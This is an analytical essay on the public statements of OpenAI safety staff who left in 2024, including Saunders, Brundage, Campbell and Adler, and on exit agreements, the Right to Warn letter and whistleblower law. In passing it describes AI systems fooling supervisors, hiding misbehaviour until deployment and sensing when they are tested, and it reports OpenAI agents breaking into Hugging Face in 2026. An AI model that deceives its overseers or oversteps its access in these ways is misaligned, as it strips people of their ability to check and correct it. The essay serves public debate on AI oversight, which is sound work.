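Two years later, NDTV summarised her statement as a call for labs to slow down, accept stronger democratic oversight and give safety processes the same weight as products. Her own posts were more about how the company ran, and asked for better decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement, as well as more attention to the effects of AI on inequality, rights and the environment. She also wrote that she shared Leike's and Sutskever's concerns and had made her decision independently of theirs.

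Nearly all of this falls under culture and leadership, and competent, trustworthy managers could fix most of it. Unlike Kokotajlo's statement, hers does not depend on AGI arriving soon, or at all, because a company that documents its decisions badly can already do harm with its existing products.

### Similar clauses at Anthropic

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Neel Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed one. He had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, and his agreement included a cash payment to him.

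Nanda's terms were much milder than OpenAI's. He had no equity that Anthropic could threaten to take away, and the company paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate changes. The ban on criticism applied to both sides and made exceptions for protected whistleblowing under British employment law and for reporting crimes. The secrecy clause still covered the agreement's existence, as OpenAI's did. Nanda says in hindsight he undervalued his ability to speak freely.

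Anthropic released him from his secret agreement when he asked, and he had little to disclose. He described himself as broadly a fan of the company, and his main criticism was that it was too willing to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between labs. Until Anthropic released him, nobody could have known that the agreement wasn't hiding a scandal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied to Habryka that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He promised that Anthropic would not enforce old agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a lie, and Nanda said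 his own agreement had been very explicit. McCandlish then clarified that he was not denying Anthropic had offered confidential agreements, and said everyone who had signed one could now say so.

Anthropic's practice was ordinary. Another user in the discussion had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained the same two clauses. The practice was also considerably less coercive than OpenAI's, because someone who turns down a standard severance deal typically loses a few weeks' or months' extra pay, not savings built up over years. But Anthropic began to remove the clauses two weeks after Piper's first story and told the public only after Habryka raised the matter. In the meantime, Nanda had signed an open letter calling for an end to such agreements while still unable to reveal his own.

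### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June 2024, argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and have only weak obligations to tell governments. It said that employees are among the few people who could disclose this information, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated. For example, an employee who reports that a lab has skipped half its safety tests may have no legal protection if no law requires the tests.

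The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- They should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
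- They should not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Nanda, who still worked there and was the only signatory with a link to Anthropic. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at the company. This suggests they expected trouble for giving their names, even after Altman's apology. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

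The letter lists loss of control over AI systems, possibly ending in human extinction, among the risks, but makes no claim about the state of alignment research. The signatories were hopeful that people could manage the risks with enough guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public. Their argument concerns who has information about the risks and what happens to employees who share it, so it would apply to a lab however good its alignment researchers were.

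The fourth principle is the most contentious. A company that adopts it agrees in advance that employees may publish some of its secrets on their own judgement, and a well-meaning employee could reveal a security weakness or instructions for misuse. The letter limits this with the condition that staff should first use an anonymous process, once an adequate one exists. Labs that dislike the fourth principle therefore have a good reason to adopt the second, which commits them to providing such a process.

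OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, that rigorous debate was crucial, and that staff already had an anonymous hotline. A company hotline meets only part of the second demand, which also covers regulators and an independent body. By July 2024, Anthropic had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. An employee said that reports went by default to McCandlish, the officer in charge of the policy, or else to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled them. She is Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, so the line offered limited independence for concerns about the company's leaders. The companies came closest to meeting the first demand, since both dropped their standard non-disparagement clauses that summer.

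California has since written part of the second demand into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with whistleblower protections, in September 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 forbids frontier labs from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The protection applies even if the danger involves no breach of the law, which addresses the letter's main complaint about existing protections. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may not be covered. It also doesn't protect statements to the press or the public.

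### Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2024

Kokotajlo gave no date for "fairly close," but his later forecasts include dates. *AI 2027*, a scenario that his AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI agents surpassing people at everything around the end of 2027. His own median estimate for AGI had already moved to 2028 in February 2025, according to a post cited in Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. It later moved to about the end of 2029 and, Wikipedia reports, into the 2030s by November 2025.

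## William Saunders's comparison with the Titanic and his Senate testimony, 2024

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024, about two months before Daniel Kokotajlo. He at first planned to leave quietly, but changed his mind because of the company's exit agreement. In September he told a US Senate subcommittee under oath that nobody knows how to keep AGI safe and under control, a problem he had spent three years researching. This is an unusually direct technical claim for a resignation statement.

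### What Saunders worked on

Saunders joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021 and stayed when it became the Superalignment team. In *William_S's Shortform*, on LessWrong, he says he first helped develop critiques, a technique in which one language model points out mistakes in another's work. He then moved to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He worked on a method that uses a language model to explain features, which are patterns inside a model that respond to something recognizable, such as legal language. Finally, he managed a team of four that studied how features work in context and released a free tool for this, Transformer Debugger.

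The Superalignment team's founders had worried that training on human ratings gives a system that fools its supervisors the same reward as an honest one. Critiques and interpretability both address this weakness. Critiques make supervisors harder to fool, and interpretability might let them check a system without relying on its behaviour. Saunders was well placed to judge how far either method had progressed, at least at OpenAI.

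### Apollo or Titanic

Saunders made his best-known remark in July 2024 on a podcast hosted by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left after claiming it felt like the 'Titanic'* quotes him as saying, "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI."

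Saunders said the Apollo programme prepared for failure. When Apollo 13 ran into serious trouble, its backup systems and the team's ability to adapt were enough to bring the crew home. The Titanic's builders concentrated on making the ship unsinkable and provided too few lifeboats. Saunders thought OpenAI relied too heavily on its existing safeguards. He found it unsettling that a company on course to change the world set its priorities for releases "more like a product company".

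The disasters he had in mind were large-scale cyberattacks and AI-assisted biological weapons. One of his "lifeboats" was delaying a new model so that researchers had time to find out what harm it could do. He told Business Insider that nobody can develop AGI with zero risk, but that he wanted the company to take all reasonable steps.

The comparison makes Apollo look a little better than it was. Apollo was also a race against a rival, and three astronauts died in a launch pad fire in 1967, though Saunders acknowledged that the programme had its problems. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the AI case. Shipbuilders in 1912 knew how to make lifeboats, and the Titanic's owners could have paid for more of them. The comparison therefore describes a failure of culture and leadership, which better managers could fix. If nobody knows how to build equivalent safeguards for AGI, even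 a very careful company is in trouble.

### The events behind his resignation

Saunders explained his reasons in more detail in an essay that August, *Principles for the AGI Race* (Saunders, 2024). When OpenAI was drafting its preparedness framework, the highest risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger humanity, but the first draft did not specify whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be at that level. By his account, a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy one.

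Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release systems rated High or Critical unless it could reduce the risk. He gives the company some credit for this, but he was still uneasy because the chief executive would make the final decision and could overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group.

The board crisis of November 2023 made things worse, and Saunders lost confidence in the old board's ability to govern and in the good faith of OpenAI's leaders. Gizmodo notes that his name is missing from a copy of the staff letter demanding Altman's return. That fits his account but is weak evidence for it, since the copy has 702 signatures and the full letter had more.

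He writes that the exit agreements then "broke my trust completely". He saw that they also undermined the framework, because OpenAI could fire a member of the Safety Advisory Group who objected to a release and use their equity to pressure them into silence. Neither the public nor the government would hear about the objection.

The leaked exit documents support this part of his case. He is the only source for the executive's question. A company could also reasonably ask it while drafting a rule, and OpenAI did adopt the commitment he wanted.

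### What he told the Senate

On 17 September 2024 Saunders testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his opening statement, published as *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said it was plausible that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

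As part of his evidence, Saunders cited o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He said OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. He had trained for the same competition for years in high school and done less well than the new model.

He was more cautious at the end of the hearing, when the chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked for predictions. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Saunders said he had seen at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, and that it would probably take longer. The written statement alone could easily give the impression that he expected AGI by 2027, which he did not say.

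Saunders said that OpenAI had pioneered some ways of testing for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. When senators asked about incentives, he said the company would promise customers a release date and only then decide how much safety work to do, with office politics influencing the decision. Internal schedules would show whether this claim about the company's culture is true.

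The specific launches discussed at the hearing were raised by Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until the crisis, rather than by Saunders. She said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. She also mentioned concerns inside OpenAI that it had not fully met its safety commitments before it launched GPT-4o a day ahead of a Google event. The press had already reported both incidents, and the second happened after Toner had left the board. Her examples make the pattern Saunders described more believable, but they are not further eyewitness evidence from inside the safety teams.

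Saunders said that for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that might slow its researchers. He did not claim that anyone had stolen a model, or say when the weaknesses existed or whether OpenAI had fixed them. Better management and more spending would resolve this complaint.

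Saunders told the subcommittee, "No one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled." He said researchers would need new approaches for systems that can manipulate their supervisors in novel ways or hide misbehaviour until deployment. The Superalignment team was supposed to develop those approaches, he said, but it no longer existed, and its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources.

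These two complaints are different. More computing power would have settled the team's complaint about resources, but it would not have given anyone the missing knowledge that day. "No one" also covers every other lab, and the sentence would still have been true in September 2024 if OpenAI had had the best-funded safety team in the world.

Later in the hearing, Saunders said he believed "we can figure out how to make this technology safe". He doubted, however, that OpenAI would be ready in time, partly because of how quickly he expected AI to advance. In *Scoop*, an article based on an interview with Saunders that summer, Marcus disagrees with him about how soon AGI might arrive but shares his worry that one chief executive could make a decision of enormous consequence alone, which would be a problem however soon AGI arrived.

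### What he asked Congress to do

Saunders wanted employees with concerns to have a clear point of contact in government, with staff who understood the technology and could act. He also wanted legal protection for employees who report a serious risk even if their company has broken no law. California's SB 53 has since given some employees part of what he wanted.

Saunders asked for mandatory outside testing before and after a model's release, with the results shared, as well as transparency rules and an independent oversight body. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing, but no law required them to. He suggested that extra requirements should apply only once tests showed that a system had reached a dangerous level of capability. He said legislators should set these requirements in advance, because otherwise a company with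 billions invested in a model would face the decision at the last minute.

Saunders answered the objection that regulation slows innovation by saying that a major AI disaster would slow it more, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. In his August essay, he also criticized Anthropic for defending an approach based on liability alone, which assumes that companies will be careful if courts can make them pay for the harm they cause. He expected the first AI catastrophe to come from a company that had miscalculated the risk or did not believe in it, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter such a company.

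These measures could stop a company from releasing a dangerous system before the missing alignment methods are developed, though they would not supply those methods. They would work only if the tests can detect the danger, which is a weakness in the proposal because Saunders had warned that a system might hide its misbehaviour until after deployment.

Saunders wrote in the essay that he planned to work on strengthening government or civil society instead of joining another lab. He later worked at METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, and METR's *William Saunders* lists him as a former staff member.

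### OpenAI's side

None of the four witnesses spoke for OpenAI, but Senator Josh Hawley read part of Altman's earlier testimony aloud. Altman had said that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and sets up monitoring. Hawley asked Toner whether this was accurate. She said the company's activities could be described that way, and that the question was how much was enough and who decided.

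Altman's description and Saunders's complaint can both be true, because a company can carry out every kind of test on its list and still give its testers too little time. Altman's assurance also did not contradict the technical claim, which OpenAI had more or less made itself when it launched the Superalignment team. Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. The company had improved in some ways, including its preparedness framework and its exit agreements, though it changed the agreements only after the press found out about them.

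### Looking inside models since 2024

Saunders did not mention interpretability in his testimony, but his own research gives some idea of the field's limits at the time. In July 2024 he posted *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* on LessWrong under the username William_S. A circuit is a part of a model that researchers think carries out a particular task. They can test this by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how well the circuit still does the task. The score is not robust if it changes a lot with the details of how researchers run the test, and a high score is then weak evidence that they have understood the model.

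By January 2026, an Anthropic team led by Jan Leike, Saunders's manager for much of his time at OpenAI, had used interpretability to correct Claude Opus 4.5 before release, making it less aware of when it was being tested. This is directly relevant to Saunders's warning, because a model can hide misbehaviour until deployment only if it can tell a test from real use.

That is real progress, but it falls well short of answering Saunders. The team looked for one property they already knew to worry about, and finding it does not rule out others. They also worked with a model whose output people can still understand, which Leike himself regards as the easy case.

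If Saunders meant absolute proof by "ensure", his claim will always be true and isn't very informative, because no engineer can completely ensure that anything is safe. A fairer standard is the one OpenAI set for the Superalignment team, which was to convince other researchers. The field has not met that standard either, since Leike and Paul Christiano still disagree about how far correcting bad behaviour removes it.

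### The three-year estimate in October 2026

Counted from the hearing, the three-year estimate ends in September 2027, about 11 months from now. Saunders gave another warning in February 2025. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Former OpenAI Engineer Warns of Impending AI Catastrophe* (2025), he said that a significant AI incident might occur within three years without proper controls. That period ends in early 2028, but the warning concerns an incident, not the arrival of AGI, so it doesn't show that he had pushed back his earlier estimate.

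Leike's reliance on Claude for his team's code suggests that AI systems have improved quickly at programming, the field in which o1 had impressed Saunders. But OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most economically valuable work, and success at programming may not carry over to jobs where results are harder to check.

Saunders warned the Senate about AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was milder than the catastrophe he feared, but it makes the 10% chance he gave of a catastrophically dangerous system by September 2027 look less far-fetched than it may have seemed to the senators. If none exists by then, that won't refute him, because he thought it would probably take longer.

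## Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler: no lab is ready for AGI, October 2024 to January 2025

On 23 October 2024, five weeks after William Saunders testified to the Senate, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI. His job was to advise its executives and board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and he wrote publicly that day that neither was ready. Unlike Saunders, he left on good terms and encouraged others to work there. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, and Steven Adler, who had led tests for dangerous capabilities, published their own statements over the next three months.

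### The AGI Readiness team

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage describes more than six years at the company. He joined the policy team as a researcher, later led policy research and finally served as senior adviser for AGI readiness. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside specialists try to make a model misbehave, and led the work on its first several system cards. He was therefore partly judging practices he had helped build.

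Brundage's job had narrowed over the years, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). He had once developed safety testing methods and studied the governance of existing AI, but by the end he dealt only with how to handle a possible superhuman AGI.

In that last role, Brundage came to divide AGI readiness into two questions: whether OpenAI could be trusted with increasingly powerful capabilities, and whether the rest of the world could manage them, partly by regulating OpenAI and its competitors. Until shortly before he left, his team included an economic research group under Pamela Mishkin. His team was also working on a scale of AI levels, because he thought the term "AGI" wrongly suggested a single threshold.

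OpenAI broke up the team when he left. The economists moved to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the remaining members joined other teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building and that lasted only 16 months. According to the blog Unreplug, the journalist Casey Newton reported that OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. These moves make it hard for outsiders to tell who, if anyone, is still doing the original team's work, though they don't prove that the work stopped.

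### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave three related reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most. The most concrete was that he lacked the time to work on several research topics he thought important and the freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and its publications were reviewed from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. He considered some limits reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

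Brundage's claim is about resources, and is milder than Daniel Kokotajlo's related complaint about a chilling effect on research into the risks of AGI. Brundage didn't allege that anyone had suppressed a finding. But he had helped write the rules and still found them too tight, so his account is hard to dismiss as naivety about how companies work. Meyer recalls an earlier dispute over a publication, in which Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, over an AI safety paper she had coauthored that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

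Brundage also wanted to be, and to look, less biased. He wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with the people in it, and that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He thought AI was improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act more urgently, but people often dismissed such claims as hype when they came from a company that sold AI.

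Finally, Brundage had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and board a fair amount about OpenAI's gaps and how to address them, and he thought he could do more to prepare the world for AGI from outside the company.

Some observers suspected that Brundage had further reasons for leaving. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes a user on X who reasoned that he must still have had things to tell OpenAI's executives, so if he had finished advising them, it was because they weren't listening. The article also questions the timing, since OpenAI was reportedly trying to restructure as a for-profit company. Brundage had just lost his economists to Chatterji, after losing some of his policy work to other senior hires, and Meyer guessed that this may have been the last straw. None of these explanations rests on direct evidence, and Brundage did not immediately reply to Meyer's request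 for comment.

Obsolete's other suggestion, that Brundage was being deliberately gentle, is harder to dismiss. Someone who believes OpenAI neglects safety has a reason to say so, because public pressure might change the company or lead to regulation. But harsh criticism puts off careful people who might otherwise join the company. Losing them does much more harm if OpenAI's leaders can be persuaded than if the leaders would ignore them anyway.

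Brundage thought ordinary employees mattered. In his farewell message, which Obsolete reproduces, he told colleagues that they had an obligation to speak up even when it was hard, and that OpenAI wouldn't make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink". He also warned that the company had limited time to improve its culture and processes. So the theory is plausible, but it lets a reader treat any friendly sentence as a concealed complaint, and it's difficult to see what Brundage could have written that would count against it.

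### What he meant by "not ready"

"Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," Brundage wrote, "and the world is also not ready." He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready at the relevant time was a different question.

Neither qualification appeared in the headlines. The headline of The Verge's *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024) did at least cover the whole industry. The full headline of Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI's AGI Czar Quits* (2024), a repost from Futurism, presented the verdict as a warning about OpenAI alone. CNBC's report, republished by NBC DFW as *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, quoted the verdict without either qualification. Meyer included the qualification about OpenAI's leaders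 but left out the one about being on track.

If OpenAI's leaders agreed with Brundage, his verdict is less of a scandal, because he was not exposing something the company denied. Their agreement would also make the verdict more believable, since executives have little reason to admit that their company is unprepared for its own product. Brundage was reporting their opinion second-hand, but he thanks Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for comments on drafts, so they had a chance to object, and also to ask him to soften other passages.

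If OpenAI's leaders agree that the company isn't ready for AGI, the question becomes why they continue to build it. The obvious answer is that AGI hasn't arrived yet and OpenAI intends to be ready when it does.

The quality of that answer depends on whether OpenAI is on track, which Brundage left open. He wrote that being on track depended on, among other things, how safety and security culture developed, how regulation affected companies' incentives, how AI capabilities advanced and how difficult safety turned out to be. Citing him as saying that alignment is too hard, or that the field is off track, goes beyond what he wrote.

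Brundage wrote that the remaining gaps in readiness for AGI were substantial enough for him to expect to work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean roughly "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". The definition is broad, since it covers security and governance as well as alignment. It is also vague, because "increasingly capable" does not specify a particular system, so nobody can say when a lab would be ready. His team's scale of levels might have helped, since a lab could be ready for one level and not for the next.

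The verdict is therefore mostly about institutions. More trustworthy leaders and unlimited safety funding would fix some of OpenAI's shortcomings, but governments would still lack the laws and staff they need. Because these gaps are in government, the half of the verdict about the world is not a claim about the technology or the pace of its development.

### The gaps he listed

Brundage told OpenAI's executives and board where the company fell short, but he did not publish that advice. This is the main weakness of his post as evidence about OpenAI. The gaps he described in public concern the whole industry and the governments that oversee it:

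- Governments lacked money and staff. He wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly, along with the Bureau of Industry and Security, so that somebody in government would know what happens to advanced AI chips after export.
- Regulation was running late. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most, which left little time to set up new institutions. He was therefore particularly interested in using existing legal powers and carrying out laws already passed, such as the EU's AI Act.
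- Companies had no good way to prove to outsiders that their systems were safe without revealing valuable or dangerous secrets.
- Many policy ideas were bad or too vague to judge, above all those about international competition.
- Policymakers did not have persuasive measurements of AI progress. Brundage had once argued that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of people's time, because many policies make sense however soon AGI arrives. He had since concluded that most policymakers won't act unless a problem looks urgent.

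His argument depends mostly on the difficulty of proving safety. He thought that companies cut corners partly because each assumes the others will and cannot check. As a result, even a lab that would willingly be careful if others were also cuts corners. He noted that his remarks about neglected safety were not specifically about OpenAI. He conceded that commercial incentives sometimes favour safety, but did not expect them to be enough for risks that are new, ambiguous, or unlikely but enormous.

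He applied similar reasoning to countries. He thought a race between democracies and autocracies would increase the likelihood of corner-cutting and of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He expected Western countries to stay well ahead of China, but thought autocratic countries had enough computing hardware to build very sophisticated systems, so a Western win would not solve the problem. Obsolete considered this perhaps the most significant part of the post, because Altman and other prominent figures were arguing that democracies had to win such a race.

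### OpenAI's response

OpenAI told CNBC that it fully supported Brundage's decision and was "deeply grateful for his contributions". A spokesperson added that independent research would let him have a wider impact. OpenAI did not address readiness in the quoted statement. That fits Brundage's belief that its leaders agreed with him, but companies also tend to be polite about employees who leave on good terms.

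OpenAI offered to support Brundage's new work with funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones. It also assured him that it would not review his publications in advance. He appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept it, because it might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

Brundage was also excited to see OpenAI "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes", and called recent additions to its board steps in the right direction. In September OpenAI had announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, as NBC DFW notes. But in July it had moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning, while saying he would still work on safety. Meyer also cites sources who said staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

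### Campbell's farewell message

Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for its API, the service through which other companies build on its models. She later moved to policy research, where she worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents and the possibility that AI systems are sentient. She left in late 2024 and published on Substack the message she had sent her colleagues.

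Campbell wrote that, with Brundage gone and the AGI Readiness team dissolved, she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively elsewhere. She was glad the company had supported "neglected, slightly weird" policy research, but it broke her heart a little that she could no longer see a place for herself to do it there. This is a resource claim, although she lacked a suitable role rather than chips or money. Brundage had written that the team's members would be distributed among other teams. For at least one close colleague, no such arrangement was good enough, though a single case can't show how much of the team's work was lost.

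On culture, Campbell said she had been unsettled by some of the changes of the past year and by the loss of many people who had shaped the company, but she didn't name the changes. In her parting advice, she reminded colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI. She also asked them to say true things even when inconvenient and to remember that they weren't building just another tech product.

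She also asked them to consider that OpenAI's existing safety methods "might not be sufficient" for the far more capable systems that the company thought could exist before the end of the decade. She hedged both the technical claim and the timeline. OpenAI had given much the same worry as its reason for creating the Superalignment team in 2023, so the idea was hardly new to her readers. She repeated it anyway, which suggests she doubted how seriously some of them took it.

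Campbell wanted to study several questions next, including the strengths and limits of testing as an approach to AI safety. Adler had spent much of his time at OpenAI on the same kind of testing.

### Adler and the race to AGI

On 27 January 2025, Adler announced on X that he had left OpenAI in late 2024, after four years. Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Adler had led safety research and programmes for product launches and more speculative long-term systems. In his Roots of Progress profile, *Steven Adler*, he says he led teams including the one that evaluated dangerous capabilities. People in that job see early what new models can do, so he was well placed to judge how fast they were improving. The job gave him less direct knowledge of how close alignment researchers were to a solution.

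Adler wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". When he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far. He gave no date for AGI and no probability of disaster, so readers can't check his statement as a forecast.

Adler said that "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today." This was uncontroversial among specialists. OpenAI had said in 2023 that it had no solution for aligning superintelligence, and Jan Leike, who was far more hopeful than Adler, still called alignment unsolved in January 2026.

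Adler added that the faster labs race, the less likely anyone is to find a solution in time. This claim concerns whether the field is on track, a question Brundage had set aside. Adler didn't say the field was bound to miss the deadline, and racing could lower the odds of success even if they were good to begin with.

The best objection to Adler's claim is that racing might also bring a solution to alignment sooner. Leike's team at Anthropic now relies on Claude for nearly all its research code, so more capable models help with alignment research. If alignment work sped up as much as everything else, a faster race would not change whether alignment or AGI came first. Adler's claim therefore holds only if some part of safety work speeds up less than the rest. That isn't self-evident, but it seems likely, since people still have to notice unexpected failures, argue about what they mean and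 agree on what to do.

Adler wrote that the world was stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". Even if one lab wanted to develop AGI responsibly, he argued, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed all of them to go faster.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Two labs that would both prefer to be careful can get stuck in one where both hurry. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a lab gains 8 points by getting ahead and its rival loses 8. Suppose also that each lab that hurries adds a risk of disaster that takes 5 points from both labs.

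| | Lab B is careful | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −13, B: 3 |
| Lab A hurries | A: 3, B: −13 | A: −10, B: −10 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets −10 by hurrying and −13 by being careful. So A should hurry whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both hurry and get −10, though each would have gotten 0 if both had been careful.

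The result depends on the numbers. If each lab's hurrying took 10 points from both labs instead of 5, A would do better to be careful whatever B did, and the trap would disappear. The race argument works only if labs think the advantage of leading is greater than the danger they add themselves. Real labs may well think this, either because they are more optimistic than Adler or because they expect someone else to cause the disaster anyway. But a lab that fully shared his fear would have a selfish reason to slow down.

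Rules can also change the payoffs. In the original example, a fine of 4 points for hurrying would make care the better choice, provided that someone could tell when a lab was hurrying. Adler asked for something similar when he hoped that labs would be candid about the "real safety regs" needed to stop the race. A law in one country would not bind labs in another, so Brundage's argument for international cooperation is also relevant here.

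DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had alarmed American investors with a model that reportedly matched the best US models at a fraction of the cost. That day, Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. Nolan, who reports both statements, quotes no reply from OpenAI to Adler. Altman's remark illustrates the point, since it shows a lab changing its schedule because of a rival, though it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests.

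Adler has kept up his criticism. In 2025 he was one of 12 former employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he discussed in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution. That July, in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, he summed up a round of podcast appearances as covering "the inadequacy of today's AI safety practices". He argued in a later essay that OpenAI's investigation into hacking by its own agents left major questions unanswered.

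### Three statements side by side

| | Culture and leadership | Resources | Technical | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Companies cut corners by default; OpenAI has limited time to improve its culture | Too little freedom to publish | How hard safety will be is uncertain | Capabilities are improving very quickly |
| Campbell | Unsettled by recent changes and the loss of colleagues | No suitable role for her after her team's end | Current safety methods might not be sufficient | Vastly more powerful systems could arrive this decade |
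| Adler | Labs should be candid about the rules they need | None | No lab has a solution to alignment | The pace is terrifying, and racing makes a solution in time less likely |

Of the three, Adler made the strongest claims about the technology but criticized OpenAI the least. His race argument would apply even to a lab with excellent leaders, and he wrote it with such a lab in mind. Campbell came closest to complaining about OpenAI, though mildly. Some staff who left earlier had more or less accused OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty, but none of these three did.

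Brundage, Campbell and Adler probably influenced one another's views, so they cannot be counted as three independent witnesses. Campbell had worked closely with Brundage, and Adler commented on drafts of Brundage's post. Their agreement is still some evidence that no lab is ready for AGI, because they had worked on different things and because Adler's claim about alignment goes beyond anything Brundage had been willing to write.

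### Brundage's later verdicts and AVERI

Brundage became blunter after he left. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 he accused OpenAI of using a post about its approach to safety to rewrite its own history. In the post, OpenAI described the road to AGI as a continuous evolution and emphasised iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, finding problems in use and then strengthening the safeguards. Brundage argued that the post subtly made the company more inclined to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In 2026 he also expressed regret about iterative deployment itself.

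Brundage objected to letting a lab release a model unless somebody proves it dangerous. Under that rule, a lab will tend to release models whose risks are new or unclear, and those were the risks that had worried him in October 2024. His criticism doesn't prove that he was hiding a grievance when he left, because he was responding to something OpenAI published months later.

Brundage's main project since then has been the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit he cofounded in 2025. It promotes outside audits of frontier labs. When it launched in January 2026, he said of AI companies, "They kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). By then, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

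Brundage uses "audit" to mean a review in which outsiders with secure access to a company's private information check its safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with a set standard. He and more than 30 coauthors proposed four levels of assurance. Level 1 involves limited outside testing, similar to what labs already pay for. Level 4 would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on.

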